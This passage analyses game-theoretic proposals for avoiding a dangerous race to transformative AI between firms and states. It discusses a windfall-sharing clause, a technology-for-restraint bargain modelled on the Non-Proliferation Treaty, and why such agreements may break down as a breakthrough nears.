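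If the winner pledges to share the prize, the loser gets something it values and has less reason to undercut the leader, so the leader can be careful. Even the winner does better by giving away most of the prize, because it is far more likely to have a prize at all. In the two-team race with *μ* = 2, an 80 percent pledge lowers the chance of disaster under full knowledge from 42 percent to 11 percent.

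A firm could benefit from this safety without promising anything itself. Bova and colleagues address this by making the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. They find that firms gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead.

The exception is a leader that is far ahead, which may refuse the 80 percent pledge. With a lead of 1, it can win safely and keep the whole prize without any clause, so the pledge would only reduce its payoff from 1 to 0.84. It would refuse whenever its lead was above 0.84. Two firms are that far apart about 3 percent of the time if *μ* is 1, but about a third of the time if *μ* is 2. Those are also the races in which one firm is most likely to dominate.

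A firm that signs early might still break its promise after winning. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They reply that firms have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit because they have so much to gain from the clause. But this incentive doesn't guarantee that a credible way exists, so the commitment problem remains.

Doubt about whether the winner will pay weakens the clause even before anyone wins. If rivals see only a one in four chance of payment, an 80 percent pledge affects their behaviour like a 20 percent one. In the example, the chance of avoiding disaster is then 36 percent, barely better than the 30 percent without a clause.

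Courts could probably enforce the pledge against an ordinary market leader, and perhaps against a very rich one. Nobody could force a winner with a decisive strategic advantage to pay. It might still pay out of conviction, but its rivals would have to trust it to do so.

A winner could honour the pledge in full and remain dominant, because it would still control the AI after giving away 80 percent of its profits. To prevent dominance, the clause would have to divide control, for instance by giving others chips and copies of the system before the race ended.

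### Trading technology for restraint

States made roughly this kind of bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to build nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, asks whether a similar exchange could prevent a race for transformative AI. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites and helps countries run them safely.

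In the model, two states can do research in each period, at a cost. Research sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both states. Nobody knows beforehand which discovery will be the breakthrough. Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, they go back to racing.

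The follower gets new technology without paying for research, the leader is guaranteed to reach the breakthrough first, and both sides suffer fewer accidents.

Paying the follower to stay out of the race often works less well than sharing technology with it. Suppose the follower would give up once it was ten discoveries behind. The leader would then stop paying at a gap of ten. Expecting this, the follower would start racing at a gap of nine, so the leader has no reason to pay at nine either. The same reasoning applies to each smaller gap, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep the agreement. Payments can still work if discoveries are rare, because the leader would then go on paying for a long time.

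In one case that Stafford and Trager calculate, a follower one discovery behind the leader refuses the bargain because it has a good chance of winning. Both sides accept when the gap is two discoveries. When it is three or more, the leader refuses because it no longer fears the follower enough. When they cut the harm from losing to a quarter, the leader refuses at every gap. Higher stakes can therefore make agreement easier, because the leader has more to fear from a close race.

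They see the same pattern in the history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should prohibit transferring nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Countries without the bomb, several of them capable of building one, objected to being permanently divided from those that had it. The final version of 1968 included their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

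Alliances and security guarantees also contributed to this. The historian Dane Swango denies that the treaty exchanged technology for restraint, and some studies find that civilian nuclear assistance makes a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager answer that the offer of help persuaded many countries to sign, and that signing made them less likely to start a weapons programme.

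The treaty also relies on inspections, but a bargain in the AI model can sometimes survive without them. A follower that does secret research has to fund it, can't openly use what it finds, and is exposed if it causes an accident. If the breakthrough is far off or accidents do serious damage, the follower loses more than it gains by cheating. Inspectors matter more when the breakthrough is close. Their task is also easier here than under Gan's common rule, because a follower that has agreed to do no research can't easily hide the staff and equipment it would need for a large project.

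### When the threat of punishment runs out

The bargain prevents a race but not dominance. The leader shares every discovery except the final breakthrough. In the model, neither player can act after that, so the follower can't punish the leader for keeping it. The leader benefits and the follower suffers forever. The nuclear bargain was different because five states already had the bomb and none of them could dictate to the rest.

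A follower accepts such a bargain partly because the loss is distant in the model. In the case where both sides accept at a gap of two, the breakthrough takes 25 periods on average if only the leader does research. Each state values every period 5 percent less than the one before, so a loss 25 periods away counts for 28 percent of the same loss today. A government that thought it was signing away its country's independence might not discount the future like this.

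The agreement also weakens before a breakthrough arrives, because the likelier the breakthrough, the sooner the punishment for breaking the agreement is expected to end. Suppose a state gains 3 by breaking a deal, then loses 1 to renewed rivalry in every later round until somebody makes the breakthrough. If the chance of a breakthrough is 10 percent a round, the punishment lasts nine rounds on average, and the state keeps the deal. At 30 percent it lasts just over two rounds, and the state breaks the deal, as it would at any chance above 25 percent.

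In Stafford and Trager's model, every discovery has the same chance of being the breakthrough, so the states never know that they are getting close. If they could see that the chance of a breakthrough would pass 25 percent in the eighth round, they would expect the deal to end then. A state that broke it in the seventh round would lose nothing later, so the deal would end in the seventh, and by the same reasoning in the sixth. Unless the states had some other reason to cooperate, the deal would never begin. Better forecasts of when the breakthrough will come could therefore destroy an agreement that had lasted only because the states could not predict the timing.
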